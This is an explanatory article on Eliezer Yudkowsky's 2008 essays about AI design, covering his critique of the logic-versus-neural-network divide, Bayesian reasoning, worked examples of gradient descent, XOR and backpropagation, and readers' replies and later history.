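# Early rationalist hopes for principled probabilistic AI and the eclipse of Bayesian graphical models

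## What were the 2008 essays on AI design, and who wrote them?

In November and December 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published six short essays on how to design an intelligent machine. People outside the field then usually divided it into two camps, one that wrote down facts and rules for a computer to reason with and one that trained neural networks, which are systems of simple connected units that loosely resemble brain cells. Yudkowsky thought this was a false choice. He admired probability theory as the physicist E. T. Jaynes taught it, and the Bayesian networks of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones depend on which. A computer can use it to work out how a piece of evidence should change the probability of everything else in the graph.

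Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, overtook Bayesian networks and other graphical models after 2012. Probabilistic programming, an attempt to make reasoning with probabilities as routine as ordinary programming, did not become the general route to AI that its advocates had hoped for. Parts of the probabilistic approach survive, some of them inside neural networks.

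### The author and the venues

Yudkowsky never attended college, according to *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with him in Scientific American. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. MIRI describes its original goal as speeding up progress towards AI smarter than people. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to believe that such an AI would not automatically share human values, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. In 2008 he called the goal of making AI share human values "Friendly AI", which is now usually called alignment.

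The essays appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson founded. Yudkowsky posted there daily for two years, according to *Rationality: Abridged*, a reader's summary of his posts. LessWrong, a community blog that opened in 2009, grew out of this writing and now also hosts the older posts. Yudkowsky's *Rationality* collects edited versions of the posts from 2006 to 2009. It is a founding text for the people around the two blogs, who came to call themselves rationalists.

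### The essays

Yudkowsky wrote the essays on AI design in the middle of a longer run of posts about intelligence. In the week before the first of them, he published *Lawful Creativity*, *Lawful Uncertainty* and *Worse Than Random*, all on the theme that good thinking follows laws even where it looks free or random. *Worse Than Random* concerns systems that improve when their designer adds randomness. According to the summary in LessWrong's *2008 Articles/Summaries*, such a system must have been doing worse than random before, and a designer who can see this should be able to build a better one without randomness.

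The six essays followed, on these dates in the archive of GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong:

- 13 November, *Selling Nonapples*: rejecting one approach to AI does not amount to proposing another.
- 15 November, *The Nature of Logic*: logic carries truth from premises to conclusions, which is a small part of what a mind has to do.
- 17 November, *Logical or Connectionist AI?*: rule-based systems and neural networks are two designs out of many.
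- 18 November, *Failure By Analogy*: a machine's resemblance to the brain is a poor reason to expect it to think.
- 18 November, *Failure By Affective Analogy*: attractive words such as "flexible" or "distributed" are a worse one.
- 7 December, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*: people who want to build an intelligence must first understand what intelligence is.

The essays are blog posts for a general audience, full of jokes and parables. GreaterWrong's estimated reading time for all six is about forty minutes. Yudkowsky gave his view of how to judge AI designs, but he reported no experiments and proposed no design of his own.

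The old LessWrong wiki groups the first three as a sequence. The December essay came during a debate with Hanson over how quickly an AI might surpass everyone else, and AI design was one of the things they disagreed about. The next day, in *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky remarked on Hanson's fondness for Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts into a database by hand. He took this to mean that they had "extremely different pictures of how intelligence works".

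### Rules, networks and probabilities

Symbolic AI derives conclusions from statements and rules that people have written. In 2008 Yudkowsky called it both "logical AI" and "GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned AI". For example, a program for a garage might contain the rule "if the engine turns over but does not start, and there is fuel in the tank, check the ignition". When a mechanic types in observations that match the rule's conditions, the program prints the advice. An expert system is a program with hundreds or thousands of such rules. Anyone can follow its reasoning line by line. But people have to think of the rules, and someone has to look at the car and decide that the engine "turns over". To the program, "ignition" is only a label that appears in certain rules.

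A neural network contains no such rules. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is the constant. The output of one unit becomes an input to others. What the network can do depends on the weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. The older name for this approach is connectionism.

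The usual training procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For example, a very simple network might have a single weight w and output w times its input. Suppose its only training example has an input of 2 and a right answer of 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The slope is negative, so increasing w would lower the error. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.05 × 16 to 1.8, which makes the output 3.6 and the squared error 5.76. A second step brings w to 2.28 and the squared error to about 2.07, and further steps bring w as close to 3 as desired. The programmer supplies the example and the procedure but never enters the number 3. Large modern networks have billions of weights, and training adjusts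 all of them on the same principle.

Bayes' theorem concerns a different matter, namely how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is the prior, and its probability afterwards is the posterior. The theorem is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that the hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

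The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose a delivery robot has to judge whether a door at the end of a corridor is open. The robot's makers know from past trips that the door is open one time in five, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The robot's cheap sensor reads "open" 90% of the time when the door is open and 30% of the time when it is shut. The likelihood ratio of an "open" reading is therefore 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. One such reading changes the odds from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 100 trips, the door is open 20 times, with 18 "open" readings, and shut 80 times, with 24 "open" readings.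 So 18 of the 42 "open" readings, or 3/7, are right.

The reading more than doubled the probability that the door is open, but the door is still more likely shut, because the prior was low and the sensor is poor. If a second, equally poor sensor also reads "open" and the two sensors err independently, the robot multiplies the odds by 3 again and gets 9 to 4, or about 69%. If one patch of glare makes both sensors misread, the second multiplication is wrong and the robot becomes too confident. Much of the work in probabilistic AI goes into tracking which pieces of evidence are independent of each other, and Pearl's networks are a way of doing that.

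Nobody disputes Bayes' theorem, which follows in a line or two from the definition of conditional probability. Bayesians make the stronger claim that probabilities are the right measure of any uncertain belief and that the theorem is the standard for revising such beliefs. Yudkowsky took this view from Jaynes, but he had not always built his ideas about AI around it.

### What Yudkowsky believed before

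Yudkowsky had already rejected both camps ten years earlier, for other reasons. In September 1998 Emmanuel Charpentier, a correspondent on a mailing list, suggested copying the brain's neural network. Charpentier wrote that artificial networks were so simple and yet so effective that one could expect memory, analogy, imagination and intuition to emerge from them. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* that both approaches were "flat wrong". People would have to program thought by hand, with much hard work, he argued, because it would not appear by magic from abstract symbols or inside a neural network. He pointed to Copycat as a model, a program by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that finds analogies by building them up from smaller elements such as bonds and groups. Charpentier's forecast has proved more accurate than the reply, since later networks did acquire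 abilities of this kind through training, without anyone programming them in individually.

In 1998, Yudkowsky was working on his own design, which he called *Coding*. It had a high level that could reason with incomplete and conflicting ideas, and that would consciously direct fast, simple algorithms underneath, much as a person uses a pocket calculator. He recalled that the document explained how to estimate probabilities when ideas conflict, so probability was one component of the design among others. A later version, *Coding a Transhuman AI* 2.0a, came out in May 2000, two months before the institute was founded, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

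Yudkowsky (2002) gave the fullest statement of his early views in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a long paper he wrote as a research fellow there. It described a mind as a system of many specialised, interdependent parts on five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He took the idea from evolutionary psychology. An animal's heart does not help it hunt in the way that claws do, but the animal would die without it. He thought the parts of a mind depend on one another in the same way, so a project that builds only one feature of human thought will produce nothing like a mind.

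He called the error behind such projects "physics envy". Physicists look for one simple law beneath many phenomena, and AI researchers had spent most of fifty years looking for one simple process beneath intelligence, whether deduction, parallel processing or randomness. Knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms does not tell anyone how to build one, and he thought knowing that a brain is made of neurons was no more helpful. Early neural network enthusiasts had boasted of using the same parallel architecture as the human brain. He wrote that they should at most have claimed the architecture of an earthworm's brain, and that even this would have been wrong.

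He was just as critical of symbolic AI. He considered semantic networks, which represent knowledge as labelled nodes joined by links, "poisonous to AI research". He did grant neural networks some generality, since people could train them on any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power", that is, any problem where small changes improve performance steadily enough for the computers of the day to find a solution. He meant this as faint praise, but it left open how many problems would meet that condition once computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude.

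Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had made a similar complaint about the search for a single key to intelligence in his 1991 paper *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy*. He thought a scientific education leads people to expect a compact explanation of everything, including intelligence, and he sided with neither the symbolic camp nor the connectionists.

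Yudkowsky reused much of his 2002 paper in 2008. In *Failure By Analogy*, he brought back the earthworm and a point about evidence that he had made in passing. Researchers had failed to build intelligence without senses, but he warned that this alone proved little, because they had also failed with machines that could not recognise faces or walk on two legs.

Yudkowsky's attitude to simple principles changed. In 2002 he had written that simplicity "is the grail of physics, not AI". In the 2008 post *Failure By Affective Analogy*, he wrote that he wanted to know the laws governing an AI's uncertainty and creativity, by which he meant the laws of probability. He had become a Bayesian in between, as he described in another 2008 post, *My Bayesian Enlightenment*. The two positions are compatible if probability theory is a standard for judging designs but leaves the design itself open, just as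 the laws of thermodynamics limit every engine without describing a particular one. Even so, readers of the 2002 paper might have been surprised by how much he now expected from a short set of equations.

### Timeline, 1988 to 2026

| Year | People and works |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Judea Pearl, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* |
| 2000 | Pearl, *Causality*; Singularity Institute |
| 2003 | E. T. Jaynes, *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (posthumous) |
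| 2005 | Sebastian Thrun's team, the driverless car Stanley |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky's essays; Noah Goodman and colleagues, the probabilistic programming language Church |
| 2009 | LessWrong; Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman, *Probabilistic Graphical Models* |
| 2012 | Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, the image-recognition network AlexNet |
| 2013 | Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, the variational autoencoder |
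| 2017 | Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, the transformer |
| 2020 | Tom Brown and colleagues, the language model GPT-3 |
| 2022 | OpenAI, ChatGPT |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| 2026 | Neural networks at the core of all the leading general-purpose AI systems |

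## Why did the essays reject the choice between logic and neural networks?

Yudkowsky thought that logic and neural networks were techniques suited to particular jobs, and that people had wrongly treated them as rival philosophies of mind. He examined logic in *The Nature of Logic* and neural networks in *Logical or Connectionist AI?*. He had attacked a similar quarrel in robotics a few days earlier, in *Selling Nonapples*.

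### What logic can do

For decades, much symbolic AI research focused on programs built around first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some of a set of objects. In the textbook example, an operator enters "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal", and the program prints "Socrates is mortal". Such programs never became generally intelligent, and some people concluded that reason was inadequate and that an AI would need emotions. Yudkowsky replied that they had overestimated how much of the reasoning the program was doing.

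Logic relates statements to models, which are collections of objects with definite properties, such as a tray of coloured shapes. Suppose every green object on the tray is round, and every round object is soft. Then every green object is soft, and nobody has to touch one to find out. The rule behind this step uses only the sentences, and it holds for any tray on which the first two are true. A valid step guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true, and the same holds for any number of valid steps in a row.

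This makes logic a good tool for checking a computer chip. Engineers can describe the transistors with statements such as "whenever X is 0, Y will be 1 one tick later", and derive from them that the chip multiplies correctly. Testing every case instead would take some 10²² years at a billion pairs a second, because there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible pairs of 64-bit numbers. The proof applies to the real chip because transistors are distinct, identifiable parts that almost always behave as described.

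Few things outside a chip are so reliable. Yudkowsky asked what happens if the premises are true only 999 times in 1,000. If each step relies on a new premise and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole chain holds is 0.999 multiplied by itself once for every step:

| Steps | Chance that every premise holds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |

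A chain of a million steps can be 99% reliable only if each premise fails no more than about once in 100 million times. Statements about people, illnesses or burglaries are far less reliable than that.

Yudkowsky also asked who did the cognitive work in the Socrates example. He imagined Socrates about to drink a cup of hemlock. A person has to pick Socrates out from the scene, decide from his shape and clothes that he is human, and type this in. The program prints that Socrates is mortal. The person then has to take this as a warning about this man and this poison, decide to save him, work out how, and knock the cup from his hand. Someone must also have noticed earlier that "human" was a useful category. Yudkowsky credited the program with "a quantum of cognitive labor", but a small one, since it only drew out a consequence of what the operator already believed.

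The rules of logic don't even determine which consequence to draw. They don't specify, for example, that one should ask whether Socrates is mortal when he lifts the cup of hemlock. For the same reason, engineers in 2008 who wanted to prove a chip correct still needed a person to suggest the lemmas, the intermediate results used in the proof. Yudkowsky concluded that logic suits verification better than discovery.

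Yudkowsky also thought classical logic was a poor match for the way people change their minds. In classical logic a proved statement stays proved, and a reasoner can forget how the proof went. Everyday conclusions sometimes have to be withdrawn. Someone who hears a burglar alarm may infer a burglary, then learn that an earthquake set it off. Researchers invented "nonmonotonic" logics in which conclusions could be withdrawn, but Yudkowsky thought they were forcing logic to do something foreign to it. He argued that Bayesian networks handled many such cases more neatly and were just as mathematical. He concluded that the failure of logical AI was no evidence against a mathematical approach to thought, because its builders had used "the wrong math" and had left the interesting parts of the problem to the operator.

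### What a neural network does

Yudkowsky began his account of neural networks with the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957. The perceptron outputs only whether the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. When it misclassifies a training example, training adjusts the weights slightly towards the right answer. Such a perceptron can learn to separate two classes only if a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, can divide them.

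It cannot learn the function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, the four cases require:

- inputs 0 and 0: b ≤ 0
- inputs 1 and 0: w₁ + b > 0
- inputs 0 and 1: w₂ + b > 0
- inputs 1 and 1: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the top and bottom lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no weights can satisfy both.

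An extra layer of units solves this problem. One unit can detect when at least one input is 1, another can detect when both are, and the output unit can then fire when exactly one is. The extra units must be nonlinear, because a linear function of linear functions is still linear. But for years researchers did not know how to train such a network, because each weight in an early layer affects the output only through the layers after it.

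Backpropagation solved this by working backwards from the error. Suppose a chain has an input of 2, a weight w = 1 from the input to a middle unit, and a weight v = 2 from the middle unit to the output. The middle value is then 2 and the output is 4. If the right answer is 6, the slope of the squared error with respect to the output is 2 × (4 − 6) = −4. Multiplying −4 by the middle value gives the slope for v, −8. Multiplying −4 by v gives the slope for the middle value, also −8, and multiplying that by the input gives the slope for w, −16. Each nonlinear unit adds one more factor. In a large network, a single backward pass gives the slopes for all the weights, which gradient descent can then adjust.

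Yudkowsky found backpropagation so simple in retrospect that, without knowing the history, he would have guessed it took "a couple of hours" to get there from the perceptron. By his count it took seventeen years, from 1957 to 1974. He concluded from the delay that simple mathematics can take decades to find, so people who proposed to leave Friendly AI until AI was close were being foolish.

He rated the mathematics of neural networks well above that of the Socrates program, and compared the two to Newton and Aristotle. He also thought a neural network was easier to analyse, because more of the thinking happens on the chip, where a researcher can look at it, and less in the head of the person who types in the facts. Yet in a chapter on AI risk published the same year, he called neural networks opaque because users cannot tell how they reach their decisions. Both remarks are defensible, because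 a researcher can read every number in a network without understanding what the numbers do together.

He objected to how enthusiasts promoted neural networks. They "left out the math", he wrote, and presented the networks as a rebellion of freedom and flexibility against rigid, centralised order. To him a neural network was only "a system with continuous parameters and differentiable behavior traveling up a performance gradient".

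### The objection about *Perceptrons*

In Yudkowsky's version of the history, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 that perceptrons could not learn XOR, and this killed neural network research for ten years. A commenter using the name Marvin Minsky replied that Yudkowsky had evidently not read *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert's book. The commenter may not have been Minsky, but Minsky made the same complaint in a recorded interview, blaming a "false rumor" for the belief that researchers had overcome the book's results.

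The commenter was right about the book. Its theorems concern whether any weights exist that would let a network recognise a pattern, so a better training method cannot overturn them. Its perceptrons also had a layer of units that took input from the picture before the output unit added up their outputs. Minsky and Papert showed that such a machine cannot tell whether the number of dark points is odd unless it has a unit that takes input from every point. XOR is this problem for a picture with two points. They proved a related limit for deciding whether the dark points form a single connected shape. Yudkowsky answered that he had never said backpropagation refuted the book.

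The commenter went further and claimed, while admitting to having no proof, that a network without loops would need about as many layers as the picture has points to recognise connected shapes. That estimate is far too high. Suppose one layer records which dark points are neighbours. The next layers can work out which points are linked by a path of at most two steps by checking whether some third point is linked to both. Repeating this gives paths of four steps, then eight, and so on, so twenty rounds of a couple of layers each are enough for a picture of a million points. The number of units grows with the cube of the number of points, which is impractical for a large picture but far from the exponential growth the commenter expected. This argument doesn't establish whether training would find the necessary weights.

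The theorem may not have been what mattered most in 1969. In Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert retold the episode as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one that modelled intelligence with artificial neurons and one that used programs. The sisters got on well until the arrival of Lord DARPA, a new monarch named after the US Defense Department's research agency, who had more money than anyone else in the kingdom. The programming sister then wanted all of his money for herself, and Minsky and Papert were her henchmen.

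### Selling nonapples

In *Selling Nonapples*, the symbolic side's opponent was the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built robots out of many small modules that respond directly to what they sense. His "subsumption architecture" has no central world model or planner. When an insect-like robot of this type catches its leg on an obstacle, it lifts the leg higher without representing the obstacle or planning a way around it. Brooks held that intelligence emerges from the interaction between such a system and its surroundings.

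As Yudkowsky understood it, few commercial systems used the architecture because it was nearly impossible to program. Each added module makes the whole robot's behaviour harder to predict. He attributed the difficulty to the kind of advice Brooks was giving. "Asynchronous", "decentralised" and "without planning" each remove a structure without supplying another, so the programmer has to put the missing order back by hand. Similarly, if a wooden wagon keeps catching fire, a proposal to build it from "nonwood" doesn't tell the builders which material to use.

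His contrasting example was CES, short for "C++ for Embedded Systems", a robot programming language by the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun. A variable in CES can hold a probability distribution instead of a single number, so a program can represent a robot as probably at one door but possibly at another, and combine readings from several unreliable sensors. Programmers can also leave gaps in the code and supply examples, and CES uses the examples to fill in the missing functions by methods such as gradient descent. Thrun wrote a program for a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines and trained it in under two hours. He estimated that comparable systems needed at least a hundred times as much code. He also used 52 lines of CES to replace a 5,000-line program for working out a robot's location.

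Yudkowsky attributed the saving to the assumptions built into the language. A learner that makes strong assumptions learns quickly where they are true and slowly where they are false. CES assumes that sensors are uncertain and that small adjustments can improve performance, and both are usually true of robots. The figures come from Thrun, who created the language, and Yudkowsky allowed that only Thrun might be able to write the program in 137 lines. The figures support neural networks as much as they support probability, since half of what CES adds is the method used to train neural networks. Thrun's team had won a desert race with the robot car Stanley, but one reader pointed out that the team's paper on the car did not mention CES.

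Several readers defended Brooks. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had asked the leader of a champion robot football team about subsumption. The leader said that it worked very well, that it was the simplest way to program many things, and that all the top teams used it. Although this account was second-hand, Yudkowsky took it seriously enough to call his own information unstable. He suggested that the method might suit a robot vacuum cleaner but not a car. That is a large exception, since according to Brooks, subsumption led directly to the Roomba, which has sold more than 30 million units and is the most-produced robot ever.

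A reader called Venu objected that asynchronous communication is a definite method, in which each process checks for messages when convenient, much as people check their mail. Venu added that if Brooks had built working robots, there must be a real architecture. Another reader noted that Brooks had insects and other animals to copy, and was not simply doing the opposite of his rivals. These replies weaken the example considerably, because someone who builds working robots has evidently settled on a specific design.

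The general point is harder to refute, though the blogger Yvain found a limit to it. If everyone is stuck searching in one attractive but barren place, "look anywhere else" can be very useful advice, even without a specific destination. Yudkowsky agreed in the case of specific false beliefs, which a person can simply drop, but he did not think this applied to someone who still has to build a machine.

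### The Lemon Glazing Fallacy

Four days later, in *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, Yudkowsky turned from bad advice to bad evidence. Supporters of neural networks argued that logical systems had failed, that intelligence was therefore not logical, and that AI needed networks instead. He called this the Lemon Glazing Fallacy, because the same template will justify any new ingredient:

- All previous attempts at AI have failed to produce true intelligence.
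- All previous attempts lacked delicious lemon glazing.
- Therefore an AI with delicious lemon glazing will work.

The failure of logic-based programs seems to support neural networks only if the audience believes these are the only two options. A salesman who divides the world into "logic" and "not logic" can count every failed logic program as evidence for his product. Yudkowsky added that a failure does not show which part of a system was at fault. A computer with its power cord unplugged does not work, but it would be wrong to conclude that a good computer must have no processor, fans or electricity.

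He offered three designs that he thought fitted neither camp. Bayesian networks can be parallel and decentralised and can learn from data, all features that connectionists advertised, but mathematicians can also prove their answers correct from the axioms of probability. His next example was a legged robot that he had seen in a video at a neuroscience seminar. Controlled by a network of about twenty neurons, it began by walking and learned to run in about a minute. Its builders had copied the network from a detailed study of biology, and each neuron had its own name and equation. The network had little in common with one trained by backpropagation, and the builders knew exactly how it worked.

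The last example was Google's translation system, which did not switch to a neural network until 2016. At a conference, someone told Yudkowsky that the system was a triumph for the unruly side of AI, because the team had built an Arabic translator from a large amount of text though none of them spoke Arabic. Yudkowsky thought this no more remarkable than a chess computer whose programmers play poor chess, and guessed that the system used well-understood Bayesian methods. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, was also there and said the team had started with a true Bayesian calculation and then moved a couple of steps away from it. Yudkowsky remarked that the calculation had probably never been strictly Bayesian, because such systems assume that pieces of evidence are independent when they are not. Norvig answered with the punchline of an old joke, saying they had settled what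 kind of algorithm it was and were "just haggling over the price".

A commenter who had followed the field in the 1980s thought Yudkowsky had the details right but the division wrong. To many people, "neural network" stood for continuous mathematics in general, as opposed to the discrete steps of logic. The two groups differed more in culture than in technique. AI researchers of the time did not learn continuous mathematics and did not want to see it in their papers, which may be one reason backpropagation took so long. The commenter also pointed out that the logical camp had never relied on a single method and had been exploring many kinds of logic since the 1970s.

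This is a strong reply, because Yudkowsky's examples fit better into a division between discrete and continuous methods. Bayesian networks compute with real-valued probabilities, the running robot's neurons followed equations, and Google's translator estimated its numbers from text. All three belong on the continuous side along with neural networks. On that reading, the enthusiasts who urged the field to leave logic for neural networks were recommending a useful direction, even if they argued for it badly.

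### Hybrids

Yudkowsky also mocked the idea of combining logic and neural networks. He pitied the "poor souls" who strained to think beyond both camps and came up with a system containing some of each. If the two methods are arbitrary points in a huge space of designs, there is no special reason to expect the midpoint between them to be a good design.

Minsky (1990) had drawn the opposite lesson from the same quarrel, arguing in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* for using many approaches together. In the version that AI Magazine printed the next year, Minsky (1991) wrote that there is "no one best way to represent knowledge", and that the time had come to build systems from diverse components. His case for hybrids was that if different kinds of knowledge need different representations, a mind that handles all of them will need several.

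Yudkowsky's joke does not answer that argument, and his own account of logic partly supports it. He had written that logic is good at verifying steps but poor at choosing them, which is a reason to pair it with something that chooses well. Scientific American has reported that many researchers think adding symbols to neural networks is the best or even the only way to get logical reasoning into AI, while others blame the networks' mistakes on too little data or computing power. Neural networks have since become good at finding mathematical proofs, including the lemmas that people had to suggest in 2008, and researchers often have a logical program check every line.

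### How far the argument goes

The failure of logic was very weak evidence for neural networks unless there were few other serious candidates. Suppose exactly one approach to AI can work. If there are two equally likely candidates and one proves hopeless, the probability that the other works rises from 50% to 100%. If there are a hundred equally likely candidates, ruling one out raises the probability of each of the rest from 1% to about 1.01%.

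Yudkowsky pushed the point too far when he insisted that a thousand failed programs in Prolog, a language for logic programming, were not even "suggestive evidence" that old-fashioned symbolic AI would never yield general intelligence. He believed it never would, even on a computer the size of the moon, and by Bayes' theorem the failures are some evidence for that belief. Suppose someone gives symbolic AI even odds of being workable, and thinks a workable approach would have had a 30% chance of succeeding by 2008. The likelihood ratio of its failure is then 0.7, so the probability that it is workable falls modestly, from 50% to about 41%.

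The same reasoning applies to neural networks. Yudkowsky observed that they too had been "failing" for thirty years, and he fairly declined to conclude anything from it. The three essays therefore contain almost no argument that neural networks would go on failing. The failures of logic and neural networks also don't count as evidence for Bayesian networks, which had to be judged by what they could do. One reader suggested that Bayesian networks might be "the hot new delicious lemon glazing", although they had been around for 23 years.

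In his reply to Venu, Yudkowsky gave a test for telling a real method from a protest. He wrote that almost any idea in AI can be made to work on a few examples, so a few working robots prove little, and that "the deadly words" are "now we just have to scale it up". Many failed AI projects fit that description, but after 2012 researchers successfully scaled up neural networks.

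## Why did their author want to understand intelligence before building it?

Yudkowsky distrusted plans to scale up a method because he thought people should be able to explain why a machine would be intelligent before expecting it to be. He argued for this in the last of the six essays, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, where he made three claims without distinguishing them: that people must understand intelligence to build it, that understanding makes the work easier, and that nobody can trust an AI whose workings are a mystery.

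### Five ways around the problem

The essay opens with a conversation between Yudkowsky and a man from outside the field, parts of which Yudkowsky had also heard from AI professionals. The man asked whether he was using neural networks, and Yudkowsky said "emphatically not". The man thought networks were wonderful because they solved problems and "we don't have any idea how they do it". Yudkowsky answered that ignorance is a fact about the ignorant person. A network that recognizes handwriting works because of its weights and would work just as well if someone understood them. The man was mistaking his own state of knowledge for a property of the network, an error Jaynes had named the mind projection fallacy.

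Yudkowsky did not deny that networks solved problems. He told the man that even if people could build an AI without understanding it, they could not predict a good outcome, and for all they knew it would "go out and slaughter orphans". The man then suggested copying the brain neuron by neuron, and was aghast to learn that Yudkowsky wanted to understand intelligence.

Yudkowsky listed five proposals that he thought came from the same habit of mind:

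1. Estimate how many operations a brain performs each second, buy a supercomputer that matches it, and run the most advanced neural networks on it.
2. Wait until the internet is so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Enter a huge number of common-sense facts into a computer and let it reason about them.
4. Scan a human brain in fine detail and duplicate the parts.
5. Simulate evolution on an enormous computer until it produces an intelligence.

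He compared all of them to hitting the problem with "a really big rock". One acquaintance, for example, insisted that AI would cost exactly a quadrillion dollars and would arrive as soon as someone was willing to pay.

Yudkowsky conceded that brain duplication and simulated evolution would eventually work with enough resources, though evolution might need a computer the size of the moon and a quintillion simulated planets. He did not say the same of the other three proposals, which relied on the internet, common-sense facts, and neural networks on a brain-sized supercomputer. Readers have since argued over whether he was predicting that neural networks would fail. Of the five proposals, the neural network one most resembles what AI companies later did, although it leaves out the better network designs and vast amounts of training data they also needed.

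Yudkowsky's concession about evolution makes it hard to dismiss neural networks in principle. Evolution has no understanding and keeps whatever changes happen to help. If a blind search like this can reach intelligence, a faster one might too, and gradient descent is much faster. In a network with a billion weights, testing a small change to each weight separately would take a billion trials, while backpropagation gets the same information with about as much computation as a few trials. The dispute then becomes one about resources, which is how he already treated evolution, although any particular network may still fail to become intelligent because its structure or training task is unsuitable.

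### The argument from flight

Yudkowsky argued against copying the brain with an argument he had set out in *Failure By Analogy*. Early inventors copied what they could see of birds and built machines with flapping wings, which stayed on the ground. A flying machine needs lift. As its wing moves forward, it pushes air downwards, and the air pushes the wing up. A designer who knows this can leave out the feathers and the flapping. Yudkowsky was fairly confident that the Wright brothers did not mention birds in their final calculations, and he wrote that their aeroplane would have flown just as high if no bird had ever existed.

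He put the same challenge to people who expected intelligence from a computer that performed 10¹⁷ operations a second because the brain's synapses do about as much. He asked them to explain to someone who had never seen a brain why that number was right and why computing power had anything to do with intelligence. He thought they could do neither, whereas the Wrights could have explained a wing to someone who had never seen a bird.

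Yudkowsky also proposed testing an argument by asking how shocked one could justifiably be if its conclusion turned out false. Astronomers who found Mercury in the orbit of Mars would have every right to be shocked, because a theory confirmed to 14 decimal places rules it out. Someone who expects house prices not to fall next year because they have not fallen for twenty years would have no such right if prices fell. Yudkowsky put the argument "it will think because it is like a brain" in the same class as the house-price forecast.

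Several readers thought Yudkowsky was too hard on analogy. One called analogies "great guess generators", and another saw no shame in trying flapping wings first, provided the inventor then checked whether they worked. A third pointed out that a sufficiently accurate simulation of a bird will fly in a simulated sky, so the argument doesn't apply to a sufficiently accurate copy of a brain. A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky accepted this for researchers willing to throw ethics "out the window" and debug flawed copies of people, but doubted that anyone had ever reproduced a useful biological circuit from the details of its neurons without knowing what the circuit did at a higher level.

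The history of flight is also more mixed than the argument suggests. The Montgolfier brothers, whose hot-air balloon first carried people into the sky in 1783, wrongly believed that smoke lifted it. The Wrights did calculate, but they used figures they had measured by testing many small wings in a home-made wind tunnel.

### Insight and detail

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which Yudkowsky (2006) drafted as a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes, gives a more careful account of how much builders need to understand. He suggested that the minimum understanding needed to build an AI falls as computers improve. Natural selection is the extreme case, because it produced intelligence with no understanding and an enormous amount of computation. Computing power can therefore partly substitute for understanding, and people may well build an AI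 that they do not understand. This contradicts the claim that they must understand intelligence first, and later events have fitted the chapter's account better.

Yudkowsky used alchemy to illustrate the more modest claim that understanding helps. Alchemists memorised libraries of things one could do with acid, and complained that the Philosopher's Stone was difficult to make. It probably never occurred to most of them that they lacked chemistry. Once scientists had discovered atoms and molecules, the work became much easier, and they knew better what they could not do. Yudkowsky thought neural network enthusiasts were in the alchemists' position. They attacked symbolic AI for years, but they could never ask its builders to explain, step by step, how logical deductions would add up to intelligence, because the same question about neural networks would have embarrassed them.

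One commenter, apparently Robin Hanson, replied that some systems "can just be a mass of details", which have to be mastered to master the system. The commenter added that anyone hoping for future insights should ask how many they need and how often such insights occur, and that the record so far was not encouraging. The answer, addressed to "Robin", was that whether compact insights exist and whether people will find them in reasonable time are separate questions, and that the first should be considered first. That is true, but a project that relies on such insights needs both answers to be yes.

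Hanson had given an example a few weeks earlier, in a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Douglas Engelbart understood by 1962 how computers could help people think, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed any key idea. He wrote that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

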